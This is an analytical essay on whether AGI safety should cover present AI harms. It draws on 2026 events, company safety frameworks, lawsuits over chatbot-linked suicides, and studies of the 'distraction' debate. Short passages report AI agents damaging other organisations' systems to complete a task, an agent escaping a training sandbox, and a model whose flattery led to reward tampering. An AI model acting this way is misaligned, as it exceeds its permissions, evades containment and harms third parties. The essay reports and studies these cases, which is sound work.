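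These are good reasons not to describe the breach as a failed machine uprising. But they don't weaken Amodei's argument much, because it doesn't depend on malice. An agent that damages other people's systems to finish a task is a standard example of misalignment. McKerchar's point is stronger, because good containment could stop a misaligned agent from doing harm. But it concerns today's agents, and Amodei is worried about much more capable ones.

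OpenAI changed its plans because of the breach. Its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) also cites early evidence about Astra's hacking ability. The company paused reinforcement learning (training by reward) for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. It held back its largest planned training run until 28 August, and some smaller experiments for longer. It paused again in September after an agent escaped from a training sandbox.

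After the breach, OpenAI concluded that it needed an approach that "extends beyond the current Preparedness Framework". The breach involved both hacking and loss of control, but the framework tracked only hacking ability and left loss of control as a research category. An event far below OpenAI's threshold for severe harm therefore exposed a gap in its policy on severe harm, which is a strong argument for including some present harms in AGI safety.

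### Catastrophic capabilities in current products

OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* on 7 August 2026 that it could not rule out that its model Astra had reached the Critical level in cybersecurity. By 1 September it had decided that Astra met the threshold, the first of its models to do so.

A model qualifies as Critical if it can find and exploit unknown flaws without help, or if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on well-protected targets when given only a general goal. In expert-led tests, Astra found unknown flaws in a well-protected browser and operating system and turned them into working attacks.

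OpenAI says Astra could cause severe harm if attackers misused it or if it took unauthorised actions by itself. The company judged that its safeguards sufficiently minimised both risks and released the model as GPT-6 Astra that month, at first limiting its most advanced hacking abilities to a group of testers.

Three weeks later, Anthropic published its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5. The company treats the model as having reached the lower of its two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. It does not think Opus 5.5 has reached the higher threshold, which concerns new weapons, because the model still has several of the weaknesses that ruled this out for Mythos 5.1. Anthropic released Opus 5.5 with the same expanded biological safeguards as its other recent models.

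These findings show that present systems can pose catastrophic risk. Two companies have already released models, Astra and Opus 5.5, with abilities that the companies' own policies connect with catastrophe. A failure of the models' safeguards could be serious whether or not either model counts as AGI. The findings don't show that anyone has used either model to build a weapon or attack a power station, and a catastrophe may lie in the future or never happen.

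Some of a developer's work on catastrophic risk already concerns its current products. When OpenAI limits who can use Astra's hacking abilities, it protects people from a model that exists now. This makes it harder to justify excluding other harms from AGI safety merely because present systems cause them. Better reasons for excluding them are that they are smaller or call for different methods.

### Deaths that happen one at a time

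The lawsuits that Ebrahim cites accuse OpenAI of psychological manipulation and wrongful death. These are allegations, and proving that a chatbot caused a suicide is difficult. But if even one of the wrongful death claims is true, a chatbot has done worse harm to a person than any agent did in the 2026 incidents.

If a chatbot's replies encouraged a user's suicide, the death would fall under OpenAI's published definition of safety and probably its definition of misalignment, but not under its framework for severe harm. The table shows how all three apply to such a case.

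| OpenAI's category | Does the death fit? | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| Safety, as defined in 2025 | Yes, since the definition sets no minimum size | A general responsibility to reduce such harm |
| Misaligned AI | Yes, if the replies went against relevant human values or OpenAI's intent | A reason to correct the model's behaviour |
| Preparedness Framework | No, since none of the tracked capabilities covers it | No threshold that could hold back a release |

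OpenAI's public policy agenda fits the first row because it lists the protection of young users under "Safety". That heading has less force than the framework, and the framework has no rule for holding back a model that responds badly to suicidal teenagers. Engineers may still work hard on the problem, and OpenAI may delay a model because of it, but outsiders have no published threshold for checking its decision.

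The framework's definition of severe harm could include suicides caused by a chatbot, because its threshold of thousands of victims doesn't require that a single event harm them all. Suppose a chatbot has 500 million users and causes one additional suicide a year for every 100,000 of them. That would be 5,000 deaths a year. If it caused one for every ten million users, there would be 50.

To find out which of these figures is nearer the truth, a developer would need to compare users' outcomes with what would have happened without the chatbot, which is much harder than testing whether a model can exploit a software flaw. Lawsuits can't provide that comparison because each concerns an individual case. Counting the users who died by suicide wouldn't be enough either, because among hundreds of millions of people, thousands die that way every year for reasons unconnected with AI, and a chatbot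 may also persuade some people to seek help.

OpenAI could reply that suicide is not a new kind of danger, and that it can study bad conversations and correct the model. DeepMind gives a similar reason for leaving ordinary harms to its "observe and mitigate" strategy. This is a sensible reason to use different methods, as long as the corrections happen quickly and work, but a poor reason to have no point at which a developer must withdraw the product, because later corrections can't help someone who has already died.

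Anthropic makes a similar division in its system card for Opus 5.5. It reports tests on child safety and mental health under "Safeguards and harmlessness", separately from the evaluations that its Responsible Scaling Policy requires. The policy sets thresholds only for catastrophic harms, although Anthropic tests for both kinds before release.

Harm to users can also be evidence about larger risks, by the same reasoning that Amodei applies to the agents. A chatbot that agrees with a despairing user because training rewarded agreement has learned a bad tendency, and a far more persuasive system with that tendency could harm millions of people. Amodei's January 2026 remarks on delusions among chatbot users lend some support to this reasoning, as does the experiment in which flattery sometimes led to reward tampering.

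Harm by present systems can belong to AGI safety as something the field tries to prevent or as evidence about something worse. Developers readily treat breaches by agents as such evidence, and sometimes harm to users too. They disagree about whether preventing present harm is within the field's scope. It would be a mistake to treat that harm only as evidence. If researchers cared about a teenager's death only for what it taught them about superintelligence, they would have no reason to prevent another once they had learned the lesson.

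### The employees' letter

In July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published a joint statement, *Pacing the Frontier*. Its 1,386 signatories wrote that the companies believed they could be close to automating AI research, and that capabilities might then grow faster than anyone's ability to understand or control the systems. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and political tools that would make a slowdown possible, but did not call for an immediate one. Their argument is about the future, and the statement doesn't mention the Hugging Face breach or any harm to users.

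The personal comments show more disagreement. Sutskever wrote that this "works only if it is done internationally" and that doing it badly could make things worse. John Schulman, the chief scientist of Thinking Machines, wanted laboratories to start designing the mechanisms voluntarily, before the government got involved. These positions are compatible while people are only designing the mechanisms, but a company that slowed down alone would violate Sutskever's condition. Leo Gao of OpenAI went further than the statement, writing that the world must coordinate to slow down a "deadly race".

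The signatories also had different harms in mind. Micah Carroll, who works on misalignment at OpenAI, was concerned about the consequences of misuse and misalignment. Edward Hughes, chief scientist of the company Inherent, wanted time to understand how widespread use of AI changes society, which is closer to structural risk.

Laura Weidinger, lead author of the 2021 paper behind the usual list of current harms, also signed, as did Shane Legg, who leads DeepMind's AGI Safety Council. Weidinger commented that if AI really will transform the world as electricity did, people had better be intentional about how they introduce it. She objects to a race without assurances about governance, safety or the public interest. Her signature shows that a person can take both sets of concerns seriously, though it can't settle how the two fields relate.

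### Why Amodei thinks 2023 was different

Amodei also signed the letter, and in September he went further, arguing that companies must slow the rate at which they improve their models. He writes that a pause "made little sense" when people proposed one in 2023, because researchers wouldn't have known what to do with the extra time. The models of 2023 couldn't act coherently as agents and weren't capable of significant deception or cyberattacks, so researchers could have learned little about alignment risks by studying them.

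He thinks current models, by contrast, are an "almost endless gold mine" of information about how to build AI well and what can go wrong. If developers had even an extra year or two to work on alignment before models reached critical levels of capability, they could greatly reduce the danger. On this view, developers would learn how to prevent a catastrophe mainly by studying how present systems misbehave. This supports OpenAI's argument that developers learn from each system about the next, but the companies learned from the agents through internal tests, not by releasing products to the public.

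The comparison with bacteria is probably too strong. In 2023 Anthropic was already studying faults such as bias and flattery as possible previews of later problems. Amodei's reasoning could also justify waiting indefinitely, because by 2029 the models of 2026 may seem just as primitive. His best answer would be that the agents in the Hugging Face breach did, on a small scale, some of the things safety researchers fear, so researchers no longer have to rely on analogies.

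Amodei proposed three steps: placing outside evaluators inside each company, coordinating among companies in democratic countries, and coordinating with authoritarian governments. Anthropic committed to the first. Altman agreed that "we need to pace the frontier", according to *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* in The Indian Express. Karpf (2026) questioned in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* whether the industry should be allowed to police itself at all.

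By November Amodei was also proposing legislation. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) wants laws that require risk assessments, testing, audits and embedded evaluators, along with limits on AI that improves itself and on the overall pace of development. He still calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first, the benefits are great, and he thinks developers can build AI safely. In December, thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complained that Amodei never explains why he believes developers can build it safely, and asked whether Amodei would support a pause that included every relevant country.

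Amodei would keep existing liability law alongside these rules. In a passage that thezvi quotes, he writes that companies should be liable for harm they cause when they "fail to exercise reasonable care", even if they have complied with AI legislation. Under that law, a family can sue over a death only after it has happened.

How lawmakers classify these harms could also decide which government may regulate them. thezvi regards deepfakes, content labels and child safety as ordinary regulatory questions, and would consider letting federal law override state law on them, but not on frontier AI. A state might then keep a strict rule against AI that helps people make weapons but lose one on how chatbots talk to children. Amodei wants any federal law to leave states free to go further in most areas.

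## Whether talk of catastrophic risk draws attention from current harms

When the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI called for slower AI development in September 2026, critics revived an old complaint that talk of catastrophe distracts people from the harms AI already does. The complaint usually combines three claims, which need different evidence:

- Public concern: people who hear about extinction worry less about bias, fraud or job losses.
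- Effort: researchers, funders and lawmakers work on catastrophe at the expense of current harms.
- Interests: the talk benefits AI companies, which is why they encourage it.

Warnings of catastrophe may be self-interested, may reduce public concern about current harms, and may lead lawmakers to neglect those harms, but none of these implies the others. A company could warn of extinction to impress investors without making the public any less worried about deepfakes. A sincere warning from somebody with nothing to sell could still lead lawmakers to neglect discrimination.

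### The critics' case

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter calling for a pause of at least six months in training systems more powerful than GPT-4. Its first footnote cited "Stochastic Parrots", a 2021 paper by Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell on the dangers of large language models. Three days after the letter was published, the four objected to it in a statement published by the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR, 2023).

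They agreed with some of the letter's proposals, such as watermarks for synthetic media, but thought that hype and fearmongering overshadowed them. They wrote that the letter addressed none of the ongoing harms: worker exploitation, data theft, the spread of synthetic media, and the concentration of power in a few hands. They called it dangerous "to distract ourselves with a fantasized AI-enabled utopia or apocalypse".

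Gebru and her co-authors also argued that talk of "powerful digital minds" encourages people to hold the machine responsible for what it does, when responsibility belongs to the people who built it. This argument does not depend on whether such talk draws attention from current harms. They wanted laws that make companies disclose their training data and hold them accountable for their products' outputs.

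The letter doesn't fit the claim about companies' interests very well, since it came from a nonprofit, the Future of Life Institute (FLI), and asked AI laboratories to pause development. In Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*, Mitchell instead said the letter's narrative "benefits the supporters of FLI". FLI's largest listed donor in 2021 was the Musk Foundation, according to PC Gamer's *That Musk-signed open letter calling for a pause on AI development*.

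In Scientific American's *AI Causes Real Harm. Let’s Focus on That over the End-of-Humanity Hype*, Bender and Alex Hanna, DAIR's director of research, accused corporate laboratories of publishing pseudoscientific reports that "misdirect regulatory attention to imaginary scenarios". Their list of real harms includes wrongful arrests, deepfake pornography, discrimination in housing and health care, and management software that underpays workers.

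Part of their case depends on what AI can do. They compared language models to enormous Magic 8 Balls (a fortune-telling toy) and called machines that go rogue a fantasy. That part is much weaker now, because by 2026 AI agents had broken into real companies' systems, whether or not the agents understood anything. But their complaint about regulators doesn't depend on it, since even a real future danger can take up time that regulators would have spent on wrongful arrests.

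Sarah Shoker, who used to lead OpenAI's geopolitics team, made a similar complaint in the Associated Press's *Anthropic and OpenAI Sound the Alarm on AI Safety* (2026). She said people were again discussing existential risk "while deprioritizing a number of other safety-critical risks that exist today". She thinks Silicon Valley is more comfortable with unproven threats than with arguments about hacking incidents, mass surveillance, war and the environmental effects of data centers. Her main example was military AI, which she said is already used to kill people.

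Hacking is a poor example of a current harm that talk of catastrophic risk draws attention from, because Amodei publicised the Hugging Face breach by giving it as one of his main reasons for slowing down. The military example is much better, because it involves deaths now.

In reply, Anthropic told the Associated Press that it had been calling for regulation for several years. OpenAI's spokesperson, Liz Bourgeois, pointed out that the company had recently paused training of its most advanced models, and said that safe development "starts with what companies like ours do ourselves". These replies address whether the companies mean what they say, but not Shoker's complaint that surveillance and war get too little attention.

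### Public concern: five headlines and 10,800 people

The best test of the claim about public concern is Hoes and Gilardi's *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025). The two University of Zurich political scientists ran three online survey experiments between February and June 2024. They recruited 3,000 Americans for the first, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons for the second, and 4,800 Americans for the third. Nobody took part twice.

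One group read five news headlines, each with a few lines of text, about AI as a threat to human existence. Other groups read about AI's immediate risks or its benefits, and a control group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that they would differ in topic but not tone.

The researchers then asked participants to rate how capable AI is of causing various harms, how likely those harms are within ten years, and how large their impact would be. The table shows the estimated effects of the existential headlines on the average ratings. An asterisk marks effects that were not statistically significant after correcting for the large number of hypotheses.

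| Rating | Scale | Study 1 | Study 2 | Study 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | 1–5 | +0.28 | – | +0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | 1–5 | +0.18 | – | +0.12* |
| Likelihood of immediate harm | 1–10 | – | +0.36* | +0.07* |
| Impact of immediate harm | 1–10 | – | −0.42* | +0.11* |

The headlines made people think AI was somewhat more capable of existential harm. If they had also distracted people from immediate harms, the ratings for those harms should have fallen, but most rose slightly or hardly changed. In Study 3, people in every group considered immediate harms more likely than existential ones and rated the impact of the two about equally.

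The exception is the drop of 0.42 points in Study 2, which is what the critics would predict. It narrowly missed significance after the correction (p = 0.051) and didn't recur in Study 3. But Study 3 wasn't an exact repetition, because it had no British participants and its participants rated every statement about a type of risk, whereas those in Study 2 rated only one. Hoes and Gilardi conclude that they found no consistent evidence of distraction, which is a fair summary and more cautious than their title.

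A survey experiment like this can't settle what years of coverage do, because five headlines are very little exposure. Participants could also rate every risk highly, whereas newspapers have limited space and ministers have limited time. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of the risks of treating AI as human, likewise treats the result as evidence against distraction in individuals, but not against distraction in funding, regulation or agenda-setting.

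Bender's more recent complaint is about the news media. Prospect's *We're all going to die, but not from AI* quotes her lament about "how expertise is being constructed in this news cycle". According to the article, journalists listen in awe to people from the industry and ignore critics or treat them as the token sceptics. Testing this would require counting whom journalists interview, and on what topics, because asking readers what worries them doesn't measure it.

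### What company researchers publish

In *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025) examined which problems companies study. They collected 9,439 papers on generative AI, published between January 2020 and March 2025, from five companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) and six American universities. With the help of a language model, they identified 1,178 papers on safety and reliability and sorted them by topic.

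The companies' safety research increasingly focused on the period before deployment, when developers test a model and train it to behave as intended. Strauss and colleagues found that research on ethics and bias now gets attention only from academics.

The study also searched titles and abstracts for words connected with high-risk uses and with problems that appear after release, including medicine, finance, misinformation, persuasion and copyright. It divided the credit for papers with authors from several institutions. By this count, 67 of the companies' papers on generative AI (4%) dealt with such subjects, as did 217 of the universities' (6%). On misinformation alone, the companies had 8 papers and the universities 53. Neither group had a paper on addiction to chatbots or users' relationships with them.

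Strauss and colleagues blame both commercial incentives and what they call "x-risk" ideology, which stresses unlikely but catastrophic futures. Their figures can't separate these causes. A company that publishes evidence of harm to its customers may help them sue it, so it would have reason to keep quiet even without any talk of extinction. The gap between 4% and 6% is also small. If fear of catastrophe had led companies to neglect these subjects, one might expect universities to study them much more, unless the same fear has spread there too, as Strauss and colleagues believe.

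Research before deployment also doesn't have to be about catastrophe. Training a chatbot not to insult people happens before release and prevents a current harm. And the keywords for behavioural problems after release included "reward-hacking", a fault that AGI safety researchers study. The count is therefore a better measure of when in a product's life researchers study it than of how much harm they hope to prevent. It also covers only published research, and a company could employ a large team to protect teenagers without ever publishing a paper about it.

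### Two groups that seldom write together

Strauss and colleagues compared companies with universities, whereas Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, compared safety researchers with ethics researchers, wherever they work. They used keywords and a language model to find papers on either subject among 102,329 from 12 conferences held between 2020 and 2025. Of the 6,442 papers they found, 2,874 contained only safety keywords, 2,959 only ethics keywords and 609 both.

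Roytburg and Miller then mapped who had written papers with whom, leaving out authors who had only one paper in the collection. They report that 83.1% of collaborations were between authors in the same group. They also found that 16.9% of pairs made up of one safety researcher and one ethics researcher were linked by a chain of at most five collaborations, compared with an expected 21.5% if the labels "safety" and "ethics" had been assigned at random.

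The divide may be less clean than these numbers suggest. Roytburg and Miller classed 51% of the authors on their map as "mixed" because their papers had keywords from both fields. They also stress that 1% of authors lie on 58% of the shortest paths between the two groups. But many research networks are held together by a few very well-connected people. The figure was still 52.9% when the labels were shuffled at random, so most of this concentration has little to do with the divide.

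Even a complete separation between the two groups wouldn't show that one took anything from the other. Heart surgeons and dermatologists rarely write papers together, but that isn't evidence that heart surgery has diverted effort from skin disease. Roytburg and Miller mention the distraction argument as one source of tension between the fields but deliberately don't judge whether it's right.

### What displacement would look like

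Whether talk of catastrophic risk draws effort from current harms depends on what people would otherwise have done. Suppose a foundation spends its entire $10 million annual budget on current harms from AI, then receives another $20 million from donors who care only about extinction risk. The share going to current harms falls from 100% to 33%, but those projects keep all their funding. If the foundation had instead moved $5 million of its original budget to work on extinction risk, its projects on current harms would have lost half their money. Only the second case is displacement, though a newspaper could report either as a shift towards catastrophic risk.

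Publication counts look more like the first case. At the ten conferences that Silva examined, the number of safety papers rose from 34 in 2020 to 1,282 in 2025. Ethics papers also increased, from 318 to 1,213, and their share of all papers rose from 4.6% to 6.0%.

The critics have a better case if the three conferences devoted to ethics are excluded. At the other seven, which cover machine learning and language processing, the share of ethics papers had fallen to 4.2% by 2025, while the share of safety papers had risen to 6.4%. Some researchers may well have switched from ethics to safety. But very few of the safety papers were mainly about catastrophic dangers, so most of these researchers would have moved to interpretability or attacks on chatbots.

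*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025), a philosophical analysis, breaks the distraction argument into causal steps and questions each of them. One step is that talk of existential risk increased hype and investment in AI. The simpler explanation is that ChatGPT increased investment, and that faster development then made more people worry about existential risk. Investment and worry may therefore have risen together because of ChatGPT, so their timing can mislead. To show that attention was diverted from current harms, researchers would need to find out what funders cut when they began funding work on catastrophic risk, or what individual scientists worked on before they changed fields.

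Displacement seems most plausible in policy, because legislators can handle only a few AI bills in a session. California's and New York's frontier AI laws cover catastrophic risk but not bias. Silva treats such laws as part of a wider political shift away from present harms. That would be displacement if legislators would otherwise have passed stronger rules on discrimination, but the laws' wording can't show whether they would have.

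The British House of Lords said that fears for humanity's existence were exaggerated and must not distract from more immediate issues, according to *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*. Warnings of catastrophe don't reliably attract money. *A big-tent or small-tent AI safety movement?*, an October 2026 essay, gives the example of pandemics, for which at least 11 high-level panels have urged better preparation since 2009. Governments never carried out most of the panels' recommendations, even though a 2019 report put the cost for most countries at $1 to $2 per person a year.

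Companies' safety frameworks can cover both catastrophic risks and current harms. Silva notes that Nvidia's framework includes "unlawful discrimination at scale", which sends a model to an independent ethics committee for review. Cohere's framework covers discriminatory results in ordinary use. OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind chose to leave such harms out of their frameworks, although the format allows them.

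### What the companies gain from warnings

Critics accuse AI companies of several motives for talking about catastrophic risk. One is advertising, on the theory that a product powerful enough to end the world must also be powerful enough to be useful at work. Serazio (2026) makes this argument in *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch*. Quanta Magazine's *Why do we tell ourselves scary stories about AI* (2026) gives an example from OpenAI's system card for GPT-4, which includes an alarming story about the model but omits how people prompted it and intervened. Whatever OpenAI's motive, the omission is a problem because readers would have been less alarmed if they had known.

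Another alleged motive is control of the rules. In the Associated Press report, Harrison Rolfes, an analyst at PitchBook, said that the largest companies are building "a wall or a moat" and "using the safety as the reason". They were about to sell shares to the public, and investors may prefer whichever company looks safest. Conrad Stosz, a former head of the US government's center for testing AI, observed that the companies weren't asking for more oversight from that agency. They planned to pick their own evaluators instead. (Stosz now works for an evaluation laboratory, so he also has an interest in how testing is organised.)

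Daniel Kokotajlo, who left OpenAI in 2024 because he feared it was not being careful enough, suspects that the companies talk about extinction to avoid being stopped. He told the Associated Press that their talk is a way to "dissipate and redirect" the political will to prevent catastrophe. Shoker thinks they do it to avoid discussing war and surveillance. Both could be right, but a finding that the companies were insincere wouldn't show whose explanation was correct.

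In *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, Alexander (2026) calls all the stories about corporate motives "clearly false". He cites a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers, mostly academics with no company affiliation. Over half put the chance that AI would cause human extinction, or a similarly permanent loss of human power, at 10% or more. He adds that the leaders now warning about AI gave the same warnings before they had companies to promote.

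These are good reasons to doubt that anybody invented the danger to raise a share price, but they are weaker evidence about how companies use a belief they already hold. Someone can sincerely fear extinction for twenty years and still mention it more often just before a share sale, though the summer's breaches are probably a better explanation for the timing. "A big-tent or small-tent AI safety movement?" adds that the warnings could be sincere but wrong, a possibility both sides tend to overlook.

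### Motives, truth and costly evidence

A company's warning can be true even if the company benefits from giving it, as when a firm that sells flood barriers warns of a flood. The motive matters more when the public has only the company's word. That motive is a reason to discount an anecdote in a system card, but hardly a reason to doubt the Hugging Face breach, which the victim also investigated.

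To learn whether companies use talk of catastrophe to avoid dealing with current harms, it would help to look at what they do when acting on their words means giving something up. The table shows three kinds of relevant evidence.

| Evidence | Would support the critics | Would count against them |
|---|---|---|
| Budgets | Spending on current harms falls as spending on catastrophic risk rises | Both grow, or neither takes staff from the other |
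| Lobbying | A company backs laws on catastrophic risk and works against laws on bias or child safety | It backs both, including rules that cost it more than its rivals |
| Commitments | It drops its promises once they become expensive | It keeps them and loses money or time |

Budgets would need careful reading, because a company whose sales double can spend more on protecting users and still do less for each of them. Staff numbers may also mislead, because people who train models to behave well work on both current and catastrophic harms.

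Companies' lobbying would most directly test the theory that warnings about extinction help them escape other rules, and their public statements are a poor substitute. Amodei's later call for compulsory audits partly answers Stosz's complaint, and the liability rules he wants to keep would cover some current harms. But writing an essay takes little effort compared with campaigning for a bill, and a company's lobbyists can oppose details of a law that its chief executive praises in general.

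The record on commitments is mixed. OpenAI's pauses in the summer and autumn of 2026 presumably slowed it relative to its rivals, although they followed embarrassing incidents and may have protected the company from worse ones. In February of that year, Anthropic had weakened its promise to pause.

These decisions are some evidence of how seriously the two companies take catastrophic risk, but they show very little about whether current harms get less attention as a result. Equivalent evidence for current harms would be a company's decision to withdraw a popular chatbot because it was bad for lonely teenagers, and to accept the lost revenue.
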